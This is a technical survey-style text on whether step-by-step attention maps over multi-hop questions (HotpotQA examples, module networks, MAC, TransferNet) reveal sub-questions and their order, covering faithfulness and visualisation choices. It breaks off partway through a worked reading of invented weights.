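# Reading sub-questions and their order from attention over the words of a multi-hop question

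## Multi-hop questions and attention over their words

Answering a multi-hop question requires combining two or more facts, usually from different places. Each single-fact lookup is a hop, and each hop answers a sub-question, a smaller question contained in the larger one. Researchers began collecting multi-hop questions in large numbers in the late 2010s, because neural networks could by then answer many single-fact questions just by matching the question against one sentence. Some of the networks they then built work in repeated passes, or reasoning steps, and compute new weights over the question's words at each step. An attention map shows these weights as a grid, usually with steps as rows and words as columns. The heavily weighted words at each step may seem to be the sub-question that the network is answering, and the order of the steps may seem to be the order of the sub-questions.

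### Two example questions

Many of the questions in this work come from HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 112,779 questions about Wikipedia articles. Yang, Qi and colleagues showed crowd workers two paragraphs at a time and asked for a question that needed both. The paragraphs usually came from two articles joined by a hyperlink, and sometimes from articles about two entries on the same list, such as a list of high mountains. The workers also marked the sentences that supported the answer. In one of the two test settings, a network receives the two needed paragraphs shuffled together with eight others found by keyword search.

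One bridge question in HotpotQA is "What government position was held by the woman who portrayed Corliss Archer in the ..." The woman is Shirley Temple, and her name is the bridge entity, meaning the answer to one sub-question that is needed to answer a later one. HotpotQA also includes comparison questions, which compare two things looked up separately, such as "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?"

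| | Corliss Archer question | Derrickson and Wood question |
|---|---|---|
| One lookup | Who portrayed Corliss Archer in the film? Shirley Temple | What is Derrickson's nationality? American |
| Another lookup | What government position did Shirley Temple hold? Chief of protocol | What is Wood's nationality? American |
| Final operation | None | Are the two the same? Yes |

Small words matter in these splits. Joan Caulfield played Corliss Archer in a Broadway play also called Kiss and Tell, so without "in the film" the first lookup could return her instead of Shirley Temple. One hop can also fail when the other succeeds. A language model's response printed in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) splits the question as the table does and correctly identifies Shirley Temple, but wrongly gives her position as Chief of Staff.

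To answer the Corliss Archer question, one has to identify the woman before looking up her government position. The only alternative is to list everyone who ever held a government post and check which of them acted in the film. The part to answer first comes at the end of the sentence, so the question is a useful test. A network that only moved its attention from left to right would produce the two sub-questions in the wrong order.

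The two men's nationalities can be looked up in either order. Both names are in the question and neither lookup needs the other's result, so only the comparison has to come later. *Break It Down* (Wolfson, Geva and colleagues, 2020) uses this question to illustrate a notation for decompositions in which a step can refer by number to the results of earlier steps. These references turn a decomposition into a graph, and two steps have a fixed order only if a chain of references connects them. *Question Decomposition with Dependency Graphs* (Hasson and Berant, 2021) sorts steps into layers to recognise two decompositions as equal even when their steps are listed in different orders. Steps that refer to no others are in layer 1, and every other step is one layer above the highest layer it refers to. The Corliss Archer lookups are therefore in layers 1 and 2, while the two nationality lookups are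 both in layer 1 and the comparison is in layer 2.

Systems built on language models still use this structure. In *Single LLM, Multiple Roles*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) have a model split a query into a graph of sub-queries, where one is the child of another if it needs the other's answer. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), a study of prompts for groups of cooperating language models, includes the Derrickson and Wood question, with the same two lookups and a comparison.

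Yang and colleagues' 2018 baseline network had an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) of 59.1 on bridge questions and 55.1 on comparison questions when given the ten paragraphs. When it had to find its paragraphs in all of Wikipedia, the bridge score fell to 30.4, but the comparison score fell only to 50.7. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to comparison questions usually naming both of the things to look up.

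HotpotQA labels every question that is not a comparison "bridge", even when a reader can check its conditions in either order, as in "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" In a sample of 100 questions, Yang and colleagues counted 42 that need a bridge entity to complete the second hop, 27 comparisons and 15 like the Pirates question. They judged that 6 needed only one paragraph, but *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) later reported a much larger share.

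A network can reach the right answer without working through the sub-questions in order, even when the question forces that order. In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested three leading systems of the time on 1,000 HotpotQA bridge questions and the two sub-questions of each. Depending on the system, 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions it answered correctly had at least one sub-question that it got wrong. Some of this is due to strict scoring, but the range is still roughly 38% to 49% when near-matches count as correct. Tang and colleagues attribute the pattern to local pattern matching, since the text around the answer often resembled the second sub-question so closely that a system didn't need to answer the first.

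Newer models do better, but not perfectly. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave Gemma-3-27B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, only the two documents each question needed, and excluded questions it could answer from fewer. In English, the model failed at least one sub-question in about 12% of the questions it got right. With questions in Chinese and at least one document in another language, it missed the first sub-question but got the second in 33%. The document containing the bridge entity still contributed at least a third of the measured influence on the answer. So the model used that document without going through an intermediate answer it could state when asked.

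### Attention as a weighted average

Attention is a way of averaging vectors in which the network computes the weights afresh for each input. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced it for translation, where the weights range over the words of the sentence to translate. Applied to a question of n words (strictly tokens, which may be parts of words), it works as follows. An encoder first turns each word into a contextual word vector u, a list of numbers that reflects the word and also its surroundings. A small trained function then gives each word a score e. The softmax function turns the scores into weights a:

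aⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

and the output is the weighted average of the vectors:

c = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

If three words have scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the word vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output would be about (0.76, 0.33), which is closest to the first word's vector but includes contributions from all three.

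The weights depend only on the gaps between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Each extra point of score multiplies a word's weight, relative to the others, by about 2.72. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 sharpens the weights to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. No weight is exactly zero. Because the weights always sum to one, a step that uses nothing from the question still assigns all its weight to the question's words, and its row in an attention map looks much like any other.

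A network can compute attention in the same way over the question, the documents or, in systems that answer questions about pictures, regions of an image. In the first step on the Corliss Archer question, attention over the question would ideally be highest on "who portrayed Corliss Archer", and attention over the documents would be highest on "Shirley Temple" in the article about the film. Her name is not in the question, so a map of attention over the question's words cannot show whether the network found it.

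A single set of attention weights for the whole question can show which words count for more overall, but it cannot show the order of the sub-questions. Showing order requires a separate set of weights at each reasoning step. The network in Jiang and Bansal (2019), *Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning*, computes one summary vector for the whole question, attention over the documents, and a new distribution over the question's words at every step.

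### Three claims in one reading

Jiang and Bansal read the step-by-step distribution as a decomposition of the question. They write that solving a multi-hop question starts with identifying the hidden sub-questions and sorting them into the correct reasoning order. They say their network does this through its weights, which signify at each step "which part of the question forms a sub-question that should be answered". That sentence contains at least three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

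The claim about location is that the attention weights at a given step fall on the words of one sub-question. Testing it requires a decomposition that somebody made without looking at the attention map. The comparison is complicated because sub-questions do not always occupy separate stretches of a sentence. For example, "nationality" occurs once in the Derrickson and Wood question but belongs to both lookups. When Hasson and Berant used a program to match decomposition steps to question words, they had to append placeholder tokens as copies of shared words, and more placeholders for steps that matched no word in the question.

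The next test is whether the steps take up each sub-question after any it depends on. A map of the Corliss Archer question fails if "government position" comes before "who portrayed". A map of the Derrickson and Wood question passes with either man first, so passing is weaker evidence. The number of reasoning steps can also differ from the number of hops. A network that always runs three steps will produce three rows for a two-hop question, and someone must decide what the extra row means before judging the order.

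The claim about use is that the answer depends on those words at that step, which an attention map alone cannot establish. Attention could move through the sub-questions in perfect order while the network got its answer another way, for instance from the summary vector of the whole question or by the pattern matching that Tang and colleagues describe. Conversely, a heavy weight on a comma may look like noise but affect the answer, if the encoder has stored the meaning of the preceding clause in the comma's vector. Evidence about use has to come from intervention, which means changing one part of the input or of the internal computation and seeing what happens to the answer.

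### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Bahdanau and colleagues were describing plausibility in 2014 when they reported that their translation maps "agree well with our intuition".

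To show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help people make better decisions, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but they reflect nothing about how the system reached those answers. They therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-made correct answers, since both measure what people think the model should have done. By that standard, matching a human decomposition in location and order shows that an attention map is plausible, but its faithfulness depends on whether the model uses what the map shows.

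Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing, and this applies even to a network designed around attention. Its heat map amounts to a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others. In erasure, one of the tests they describe, deleting the words that the map rates highest should change the answer, and deleting the lowest-rated words should not. Such tests rely on an assumption that they are careful not to endorse, that each word contributes independently of the rest. That assumption is doubtful for a question like the Corliss Archer one, where deleting "film" may matter only because "Kiss and Tell" is also a play.

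They also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, for a particular model and task or a particular region of inputs, rather than as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the computation it describes and so loses information, which means there will always be some input on which the explanation is wrong. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". By this standard, a map of attention over question words could describe one network well and another poorly, or be reliable on bridge questions but not on comparison questions.

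## Choosing a model that gives one attention map per step

Most networks that attend to the question step by step were built to answer questions about pictures. Researchers usually tested them on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes of blocks, balls and cylinders with machine-generated questions. A question might ask for the size of a cylinder left of a metal thing that is itself left of a sphere. Each question comes with the program that generated it, so researchers know the correct operations and their order.

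The first networks in this line of work had no attention over the question. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) built a network for each question from modules, small networks that each perform one kind of operation. A grammatical parser reduced "what color is the truck" to color(truck), which was turned into two modules, one to locate the truck and another to name its colour. Each word had a module with its own weights. The decomposition was easy to see, but it came from the parser, so it was not evidence that the network had learned to decompose questions.

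### Predicting modules and words together

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, replaced the parser with a network that predicts the layout. Their end-to-end module networks use an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time, to turn the question into contextual word vectors u₁ to uₙ. Another LSTM, the decoder, then outputs one module per step. If hₜ is the decoder's state at step t, the score of word j is

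eₜⱼ = w · tanh(Auⱼ + Bhₜ)

where A, B and w are learned. A softmax over the words turns the scores into weights aₜⱼ, which form row t of the attention map.

The network uses each row of attention weights twice. It averages the contextual vectors with these weights to help choose the module, and it averages the plain word embeddings, which the encoder has not yet combined with context, to give the module its text input. If nearly all the weight in a row is on "ball", the module receives almost exactly the embedding of "ball". The later designs average contextual vectors instead, so the same row could also give the module information about neighbouring words.

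The decoder lists the modules in reverse Polish notation, which puts each operation after the ones that supply its inputs. For "What object is next to the table?" a suitable list is find (locate the table), relocate (shift to whatever is next to it), and describe (name that object). Because the notation guarantees that a module comes later in the map than those it depends on, the order of the modules is weak evidence that the network has learned the order of the sub-questions. The notation also doesn't help put each module's attention weight on the right words.

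### The controller in MAC, Stack-NMN and the HotpotQA network

*Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) replaced specialised modules with one general-purpose cell. Its MAC network (for memory, attention and composition) repeats this cell, 12 times in the main CLEVR experiments. In each cell, a control unit computes attention over the question, a read unit uses the result to attend to the image, and a write unit updates a memory vector that holds the intermediate result. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) combined a similar control unit with specialised modules in a network called Stack-NMN, which Jiang and Bansal adapted to text for HotpotQA. The equations below are Jiang and Bansal's, and the other two networks differ only in details.

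An encoder turns the question into contextual vectors u₁ to uₙ, and a further layer condenses these into one summary vector q. Each step t begins by transforming q with a matrix and an offset that belong to that step alone:

qₜ = Wₜq + bₜ

All the controller's other parameters are the same at every step. The network then joins qₜ to the control vector from the step before and mixes the two:

vₜ = V[cₜ₋₁; qₜ] + b

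The semicolon means that the two vectors sit end to end in one longer vector. Next, every word gets a score for how well its vector matches vₜ:

eₜⱼ = w · (vₜ ⊙ uⱼ) + d

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the learned vector w sets how much each entry counts. The constant d raises every score equally, so it has no effect on the map. A softmax over the words gives the weights aₜⱼ, and the weighted average of the word vectors is the new control vector, cₜ. This vector tells the modules what to look for at step t, and it also enters the mix at step t + 1. The weights for the modules themselves come from vₜ:

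pₜ = softmax(Svₜ)

where the matrix S has one row per module. Because pₜ depends on vₜ and not on cₜ, the words in row t of the map do not determine the module at step t. They can only influence later choices.

An invented example shows how the previous control vector can move the attention. Suppose "portrayed" has the vector (2, 0), "government" has (0, 2), w is (1, 1) and the starting control vector is zero. Suppose V has learned to subtract, so that vₜ = qₜ − cₜ₋₁. If q₁ is (1, 0), the two words score 2 and 0, which gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12 and a control vector of (1.76, 0.24). Let q₂ be (1.5, 1.5), which on its own would give the words equal weight. Then v₂ is (−0.26, 1.26), and the weights become 0.05 and 0.95. The attention has moved to "government" because the network subtracted the previous control vector. The design doesn't require V to learn this, though. The network could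 also move its attention through Wₜ alone, on a schedule that ignores the earlier steps.

Jiang and Bansal's controller chooses among four modules:

- Find multiplies each document word's vector by cₜ, compares the results with the question's words, and produces attention over the documents.
- Relocate starts from the attention that an earlier module produced. It averages the document vectors with those weights to get a vector for the bridge entity, multiplies the document vectors by it, and then runs Find on them.
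- Compare takes two earlier results and combines them with cₜ into a vector from which the network can predict yes or no.
- NoOp changes nothing, which lets a short question fill a network with more steps than it needs.

The modules exchange results through a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. On the Corliss Archer question, Find should add its result to the stack and Relocate should remove it. On the Derrickson and Wood question, two Find steps should each add a result and Compare should remove both.

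At every step, the network runs all four modules and averages their outputs with the weights pₜ, so that training can adjust every parameter by following gradients back from the answer. A row would be hard to label if several modules shared the weight, but in practice one module can get nearly all of it. Stack-NMN, which has nine modules for images, put over 98% of the weight on one module on average, even when Hu and colleagues gave it no example layouts. Forcing it to use only the module with the most weight lowered its CLEVR accuracy from 93.0% to 90.0%.

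The modules are named for what their designers intended them to do, but the network may use them differently. When Jiang and Bansal removed Relocate, exact match (the percentage of answers identical to the correct one) on bridge questions fell from 49.85 to 46.11. Removing Compare lowered exact match on comparison questions from 51.24 to 49.76. Both drops are modest, so the remaining modules could largely replace the one removed.

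### Maps fixed before any evidence

The controller's equations include nothing from the documents. The control vector at step 1 depends on the question and a starting vector, and each later one depends on the question and the previous control vector. After training, the question therefore determines the whole map before the network uses any evidence. This is also true of MAC and Stack-NMN, where the evidence is an image, and of the 2017 end-to-end module networks, whose decoder receives only the question and its own earlier module choices. *TransferNet* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2021) also removes the link between steps. Its network answers questions by moving through a graph of entities. It scores the words using only the question and the step number, so it could compute the map's rows in any order.

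On the Corliss Archer question, this means that if the map moves to "government position" in row 2, it does so whether the Find module in step 1 located Shirley Temple, Joan Caulfield or nobody. The map shows only the plan, which can look perfect even when the lookups fail. Anyone with the code can check this by running one question with two different sets of documents. If the maps differ, either the code departs from the published equations or some random element of training is still switched on.

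A fixed plan can still lead to the right answer because other parts of the network use the results of earlier steps. In one of Hudson and Manning's examples, the control vector at step 2 represents "the sphere in front". The read unit combines this vector with the memory of a blue block from step 1 to locate the sphere in front of that block.

The argument applies to the main version of Jiang and Bansal's network, which starts from GloVe embeddings, where each word has one fixed vector. They also built a version on BERT, a pretrained transformer that usually takes a question and a document together as one sequence. If it does so here, the question's word vectors already contain information from the documents, so the attention map can vary with the documents.

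How much this matters depends on the question. The wording of the Corliss Archer question settles the order, and no document could change it. But sometimes the evidence determines how many hops a question needs. *RFKG-CoT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking who Justin Bieber's brother is. Its system searches a knowledge graph, a database of entities joined by named relations. If the graph has a "brother" relation, one hop is enough. If it doesn't, the system has to find his father and then the father's other sons. A controller that receives only the question has to plan the same steps in both cases.

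### Designs that feed results back

The simplest way to let evidence affect the map is to add it to the mix. Selvakumar, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Interpretability in Natural Language Question Answering*, adapted MAC to bAbI, a set of short synthetic stories with questions. Their control unit also receives the memory vector m from the previous step:

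vₜ = V[cₜ₋₁; qₜ; mₜ₋₁] + b

One of their questions is "What is Jessica afraid of?", where the story reveals that Jessica is a mouse and, separately, what mice fear. Because the equation includes memory, row 2 can depend on whether step 1 found that Jessica is a mouse. Selvakumar and colleagues report a steep drop in performance when they removed this connection. But with the connection, a shift between two rows may come from the question or from the story, and a reader can't tell which from the map alone.

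At each step, Zhang and colleagues' network computes a control vector from the question's words, uses it to score every relation in the graph, and discards the relations that don't lead from the current entities to any entity. It then scores the words for the next step using the question vector and a vector summarising the remaining relations. The network passes the paths it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Per-step question attention was therefore still used in late 2025, but as one component beside a language model. Its maps may help explain which paths the network found, but not how the language model used them.

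Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2018), in *An Interpretable Reasoning Network for Multi-Relation Question Answering*, took another approach, in which the network subtracts each part of the question after using it. It starts by adding up the plain word embeddings, z₀ = x₁ + … + xₙ, and sets a state vector s₀ to the embedding of the entity that the question names. At step t it gives each relation k in a knowledge base the score

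(Prₖ) · zₜ₋₁ + (Qrₖ) · sₜ₋₁

where rₖ is the relation's embedding and P and Q are learned matrices. A softmax over the relations turns these scores into weights, and r̂ₜ is the weighted average of the relation embeddings. Both vectors then change:

zₜ = zₜ₋₁ − Pr̂ₜ

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + Qr̂ₜ

For "How old is Obama's daughter?", the network should predict the relation Children, then Age, then a Terminal relation that ends the process. When it predicts Children, it subtracts something close to the vector for "daughter", so "how old" dominates the next step.

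This Interpretable Reasoning Network has no attention over the question's words; its softmax ranges over relations. A reader can still calculate each word's contribution because z₀ is a plain sum, so word j adds exactly (Prₖ) · xⱼ to the score of relation k. These contributions can be negative and don't sum to one. For a given relation, they are also the same at every step, because the later subtractions aren't tied to particular words. Only the winning relation changes. Zhou and colleagues instead list the question words whose vectors lie closest to each relation, such as "working" and "occupation" for Profession.

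Adding the embeddings also discards word order. A question about the spouse of someone's child can contain the same words as one about the child of someone's spouse, and the network must then predict the same relations in the same order for both. Yet Zhou and colleagues report that the network got every relation right at every hop on the smaller version of PathQuestion, a dataset they generated from templates. The set of words and the named entity must have been enough to determine the order of the relations there, so the dataset is a poor test of whether a network can recover that order from a sentence.

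This also weakens a result from a later network that does compute weights over the question's tokens. *Question-Aware Memory Network for Multi-hop Question Answering in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) includes a map of attention moving from "mother" to "father" to "religious belief" in a PathQuestion example. The question names the three relations in that order, so attention that moved left to right would produce the same map.

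In the Interpretable Reasoning Network, the predicted relations affect the next step, but the entities the network finds do not. It failed, for example, on a question about where the child of Joseph P. Kennedy Sr. died. The network found Rosemary Kennedy as the intermediate entity, but the knowledge base didn't include her death, and the network couldn't go back and try another of his children.

### What the networks train on

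An attention map shows more about what a network learned by itself if nobody supplied the decomposition during training. The designs differ widely in this respect.

| Design | What each row depends on | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end module networks | Question, earlier module choices | Expert layouts, then answers |
| MAC | Question, earlier control vectors | Answers |
| Stack-NMN | Question, earlier control vectors | Answers, with or without expert layouts |
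| HotpotQA module network | Question, earlier control vectors | Answers and a bridge-entity label |
| MAC for text | Question, earlier control vectors, memory | Answers |
| TransferNet | Question, step number | Answers |
| Interpretable Reasoning Network (rows are relations) | Question, named entity, earlier relations | Full answer paths, or answers |

An expert layout is a list of modules that people consider right for a question. For CLEVR, Hu and colleagues (2017) produced these layouts by converting each question's program with hand-written rules. They first trained the network to imitate the layouts, then used reinforcement learning to search for better ones by trying out layouts and making the successful ones more likely. They needed reinforcement learning because the network picks a single module at each step, and gradients can't pass through that choice. Accuracy was 69.0% with reinforcement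 learning alone, 78.9% with imitation alone and 83.7% with imitation followed by reinforcement learning. On questions that compare colours, the search raised accuracy from 52.5% to 82.8%, so the expert layouts were not always the best ones for the network.

Expert layouts specify the modules but not the words that go with them. The network learns the word weights indirectly, from the answers and from the weights' role in choosing each module. But training it to imitate the correct sequence of operations still helps it a lot with the order of the steps.

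Stack-NMN depends less on expert layouts because its blend of modules lets gradients through. Its accuracy was 96.5% with them and 93.0% without. Hu and colleagues also asked people to predict from the maps and other intermediate outputs whether the network would answer correctly, and people did worse when it had trained on expert layouts. The researchers suspected that the network was producing intuitive layouts by copying its training data while solving the problem in some other way. If so, supervision had made the explanation more plausible but less faithful to how the network reached its answer.

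Zhou and colleagues trained their network with even more supervision, giving it the correct relation and entity at every hop. When they trained it on answers only, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from 96.0% to 91.9% on the smaller PathQuestion dataset and from 72.5% to 63.0% on the larger one.

### The bridge-entity label

HotpotQA has no programs or answer paths, and Jiang and Bansal found that the answer alone was too weak a signal. The controller had no supervision on which words belonged to which step. If the network answered the Corliss Archer question correctly while attending to "government position" in both steps, training would reinforce that attention pattern.

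To fix this, they trained the first Find module to locate the bridge entity. HotpotQA doesn't label bridge entities, so they used the title of one supporting article that also appears in the text of the other. For the Corliss Archer question this should give "Shirley Temple". The label applies to attention over the documents and affects the question attention only indirectly. Find uses c₁ to search the documents, so it will locate Shirley Temple more easily if c₁ carries information from "who portrayed Corliss Archer". Training therefore pushes the weights in row 1 towards those words.

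Removing the label lowered exact match on the test questions from 49.58 to 45.91, and F1 from 62.71 to 57.22. Without the label, the network still outscored a comparable single-hop network, which had an exact match of 42.7. On the development questions, removing the label lowered scores by about four points on bridge questions and more than two on comparison questions. Comparison questions don't depend on a bridge entity, so the label must have helped the network learn more than the order of hops.

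This experiment shows that the label helps the network answer, but it did not measure the maps, which might be scrambled or look much the same without the label. The order in Jiang and Bansal's maps is also partly a result of supervision, because the label trained the network to focus row 1 on the words describing the bridge entity. Row 2 is more interesting because the network had no label for it.

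### Two-phase training

Earlier module networks trained the controller and the modules together on the same questions. When Jiang and Bansal tried this, the controller converged in fewer than 20 iterations, meaning it chose its modules with probability near 1. The modules had barely begun to learn by then, so the controller settled on a layout before there was evidence of which layouts worked. Jiang and Bansal also thought joint training was likely to make the network overfit to shortcuts that allow training questions to be answered in a single hop.

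They therefore borrowed a method from neural architecture search, the automatic search for good network designs. The modules train for one full pass over the training set while the controller stays fixed. Then the controller trains on the development set while the modules stay fixed, and the two phases alternate until the system converges. The controller thus learns from questions the modules were not trained on, where memorised answers don't help. But both sets come from the same collection and presumably allow many of the same shortcuts, so this method can limit memorisation without removing the shortcuts.

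With this method, the controller trained on the development set, which is normally used to check a network on questions outside its training. Jiang and Bansal chose their published maps at random from the first ten development questions, so the controller had probably trained on those questions. Maps of the 3,703 questions they kept apart for testing would be better evidence.

### Which design to choose for readable maps

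For questions about text, Jiang and Bansal's network is the natural starting point. Each row comes with a module name, which makes it easier to tell a lookup from a comparison or an idle step. The attention over the documents shows whether the Find module located the bridge entity. To find out whether the order emerges without help, a reader can train the version without the bridge label, which scores about four points lower.

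MAC trains on answers alone and had the highest CLEVR accuracy of these designs, 98.9%. But its rows have no module names, and twelve rows are a lot to interpret for a three-hop question. In *Compostional Attention Networks for Real-World Reasoning*, the notes that accompany their code, Hudson and Manning (2018) recommend using four to eight cells for readable maps because longer networks learn more effective methods that tend to be harder to interpret.

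MAC can also attend to plain word embeddings, which removes the doubt about what a word's vector contains. This lowered accuracy only from 98.9% to 98.3% with the full CLEVR training set, which seems a good trade, but from 84.5% to 61.4% with a tenth of the data. On a small dataset, a network that attends to plain embeddings would therefore probably be too inaccurate to be worth explaining.

Stack-NMN is less accurate than MAC, but human raters found its steps clearer. The 2017 end-to-end module networks link weights to words most directly, and they output only as many modules as the layout needs, so their maps have no idle rows. A drawback is that they depend on expert layouts, which take a lot of work to produce for questions that people wrote and already supply much of the order that the map is supposed to reveal.

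If the facts are in a knowledge graph, TransferNet is easier to check than any of these. It gives a score for each relation and entity with every row, so a reader can see whether attention to "the wife of" led to the spouse relation and then to the right person. When the relations are labels and not free text, the question affects each hop's relation scores only through that hop's control vector. Its only other effect on the answer is to set how much each hop counts towards it. Shi and colleagues trained the network on answers alone, and it reached 100% accuracy on the two- and three-hop questions in MetaQA, a dataset of template questions about films. The Interpretable Reasoning Network also predicts a relation at each step and stops by itself, but it connects those relations to the question's words only indirectly.

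## Drawing the map and reading it

An attention map starts as a table of softmax weights. For the 18-word Corliss Archer question and a two-step network, the table has 36 numbers. Common displays keep different amounts of this table, so they let a reader check different claims.

### Types of display

| Display | Words at each step (location) | Order of sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-token heat map | Yes | Yes |
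| Question text, highlighted once per step | Yes | Yes, if there are few steps |
| List of top words per step | Only if it includes the weights | Only if it includes the weights |
| Question map with the matching document or image map and module name | Yes, and what each lookup found | Yes, and which steps were idle |

None of them can establish that the answer depends on the highlighted words.

A heat map keeps the whole table, so a reader can compare words along a row and follow one word down a column. Highlighted text reads more like a sentence, but to follow a word from step to step, the reader has to compare shades on separate lines. *Would you like fries with that?* (Ivison, 2020), a thesis that adapts MAC to HotpotQA, highlights both the question and the documents. Because the documents are long, Ivison cut low-weight passages from some of the printed examples. The cuts make those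 examples readable but also make the attention look more concentrated than it was.

Of the ways to show attention, a list of top words discards the most information. A step that spreads its weight almost evenly across the question still has three top words, and they look just as definite as three words that together hold 90% of the weight. Hu and colleagues reduce this problem by printing the most-attended words beside the module name and the module's image map.

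The image or document map shows what a lookup found. One of Hudson and Manning's examples moves from a green ball to the red cylinder on its left and then to a yellow cylinder. In the second step, the image attention falls on the red cylinder and not on the other red rubber objects. The question attention would look the same whichever red object the network picked.

Zhou and colleagues draw a heat map with relations as columns instead of words. For a question about what John Hays Hammond's kid does for a living, the darkest cells are Children, then Profession, then Terminal. The map shows the order of operations clearly, but readers have to connect Children to "kid" themselves. It also doesn't show which child the network found. On two-hop questions about the 2014 football World Cup, the network predicted both relations correctly every time, but its first entity matched the labelled one in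 only 53.1% of cases. Many of the mismatches may be harmless, since one relation can lead to several valid entities, but readers could see them only if the entities were displayed.

Another option is to draw the full matrix of scores between question words and document words, as Ivison does for a baseline network without MAC cells. His matrices have about 17 question tokens on one side and about 1,000 document tokens on the other. That makes roughly 17,000 cells, compared with 34 in a two-step map of the same question. The words did not fit along the axes, so he labelled the axes with token numbers.

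The matrix is hard to read partly because of its size, but also because its cells hold raw scores, which the network converts into weights in two ways. For each document word, it computes a distribution over the question's words. It also takes the highest score for each document word and computes a single distribution over the document. A dark cell can therefore affect one calculation much more than the other. The matrix also has no axis for steps, so it can't show their order. Ivison also tried shading each document word by its relevance to the question, which is much easier to read but, as he notes, shows only half of the mechanism.

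### Choices that change the impression

The colour scale can create a pattern or hide one. Suppose an idle step puts a weight of between 0.04 and 0.07 on every word, while the highest weight elsewhere in the map is 0.32. If each row has its own scale, the 0.07 gets the same full colour as the 0.32, and the idle step seems to have a clear focus. With one scale for the whole map, the 0.07 is pale.

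A single scale for all rows makes long sub-questions look faint. A weight of 0.85 spread evenly over 12 words is 0.07 per word, while 0.80 over six words is 0.13 per word. The longer sub-question would look about half as dark despite having more total weight. It is best to keep the single scale and print each sub-question's total weight next to its row.

People also misjudge the shades. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences with randomly shaded words and asked how important a given word had been to a model. The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But the workers also gave higher ratings to longer words, up to about eight letters, and lower ratings to words in longer sentences. They judged shades relative to one another, and some treated a very pale shade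 as no weight. One worker gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they didn't see why a full stop would be important.

In highlighted text, "government" will therefore probably look more important than "who" when both have the same weight. Bar charts removed the effect of word length in a follow-up study, but people still judged the words relative to one another. A heat map with cells of equal width should also reduce the effect, since a long word gets no extra colour, although Schuff and colleagues did not test this.

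Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that marking the words around a word changes how important it seems. They question whether researchers should keep presenting such explanations word by word. For a multi-hop question, the natural alternative is to present all the words of one sub-question as a single span.

Recent work on language models also pools tokens into spans. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) divides a prompt into blocks, such as the question and each document, and averages the attention per token within each block. It then converts the documents' weights into shares within each layer or attention head and colours the change in these shares between two versions of the prompt. This makes shifts between documents easy to see, but it discards the total attention the documents receive, so a layer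 that gives them 1% of its attention can be as brightly coloured as one that gives them 50%.

Models such as BERT split rare words into pieces, so "Corliss" may take up several columns. Adding the pieces' weights gives the word's total weight and keeps the row's sum at one, while averaging them makes the row sum to less than one. These models also add marker tokens at the start and end of a text, and leaving them off the map can be misleading. If the markers had 0.40 of a row's weight and the inner sub-question had 0.51, removing the markers and rescaling the rest would raise the inner sub-question's share to 0.85.

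Removing function words is risky for multi-hop questions because standard lists of words to ignore usually include "or" and "and", which can specify how to combine two results. The word "same" has a similar role in the Derrickson and Wood question. It's safer to keep every word in the map and do the calculations both with and without the function words.

Idle steps need a label because their attention rows sum to one like any other row. In module networks, the label is the weight on NoOp. MAC has an optional gate that can keep the old memory and discard a step's new result. If the gate is in use, its value should appear beside the row, because a step whose result is discarded can influence the answer only through later control vectors.

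### A worked reading of the Corliss Archer question

The weights below are invented. They stand for a network with two active steps, Find and then Relocate.

| Words | Sub-question | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Outer | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| government position | Outer | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| was held by | Outer | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| the woman | Inner | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| who portrayed | Inner | 0.34 | 0.05 |
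| Corliss Archer | Inner | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| in the film | Inner | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Kiss and Tell | Inner | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The reading has six stages:

1. Divide the question and write down the required order before looking at the weights. The division here is Jiang and Bansal's. The inner sub-question has 12 words, the outer one has 6, and the inner one must come first.
2. Check that each row adds up to one, including any tokens missing from the display, and use the module names to set aside idle rows. Both rows here are complete and active.
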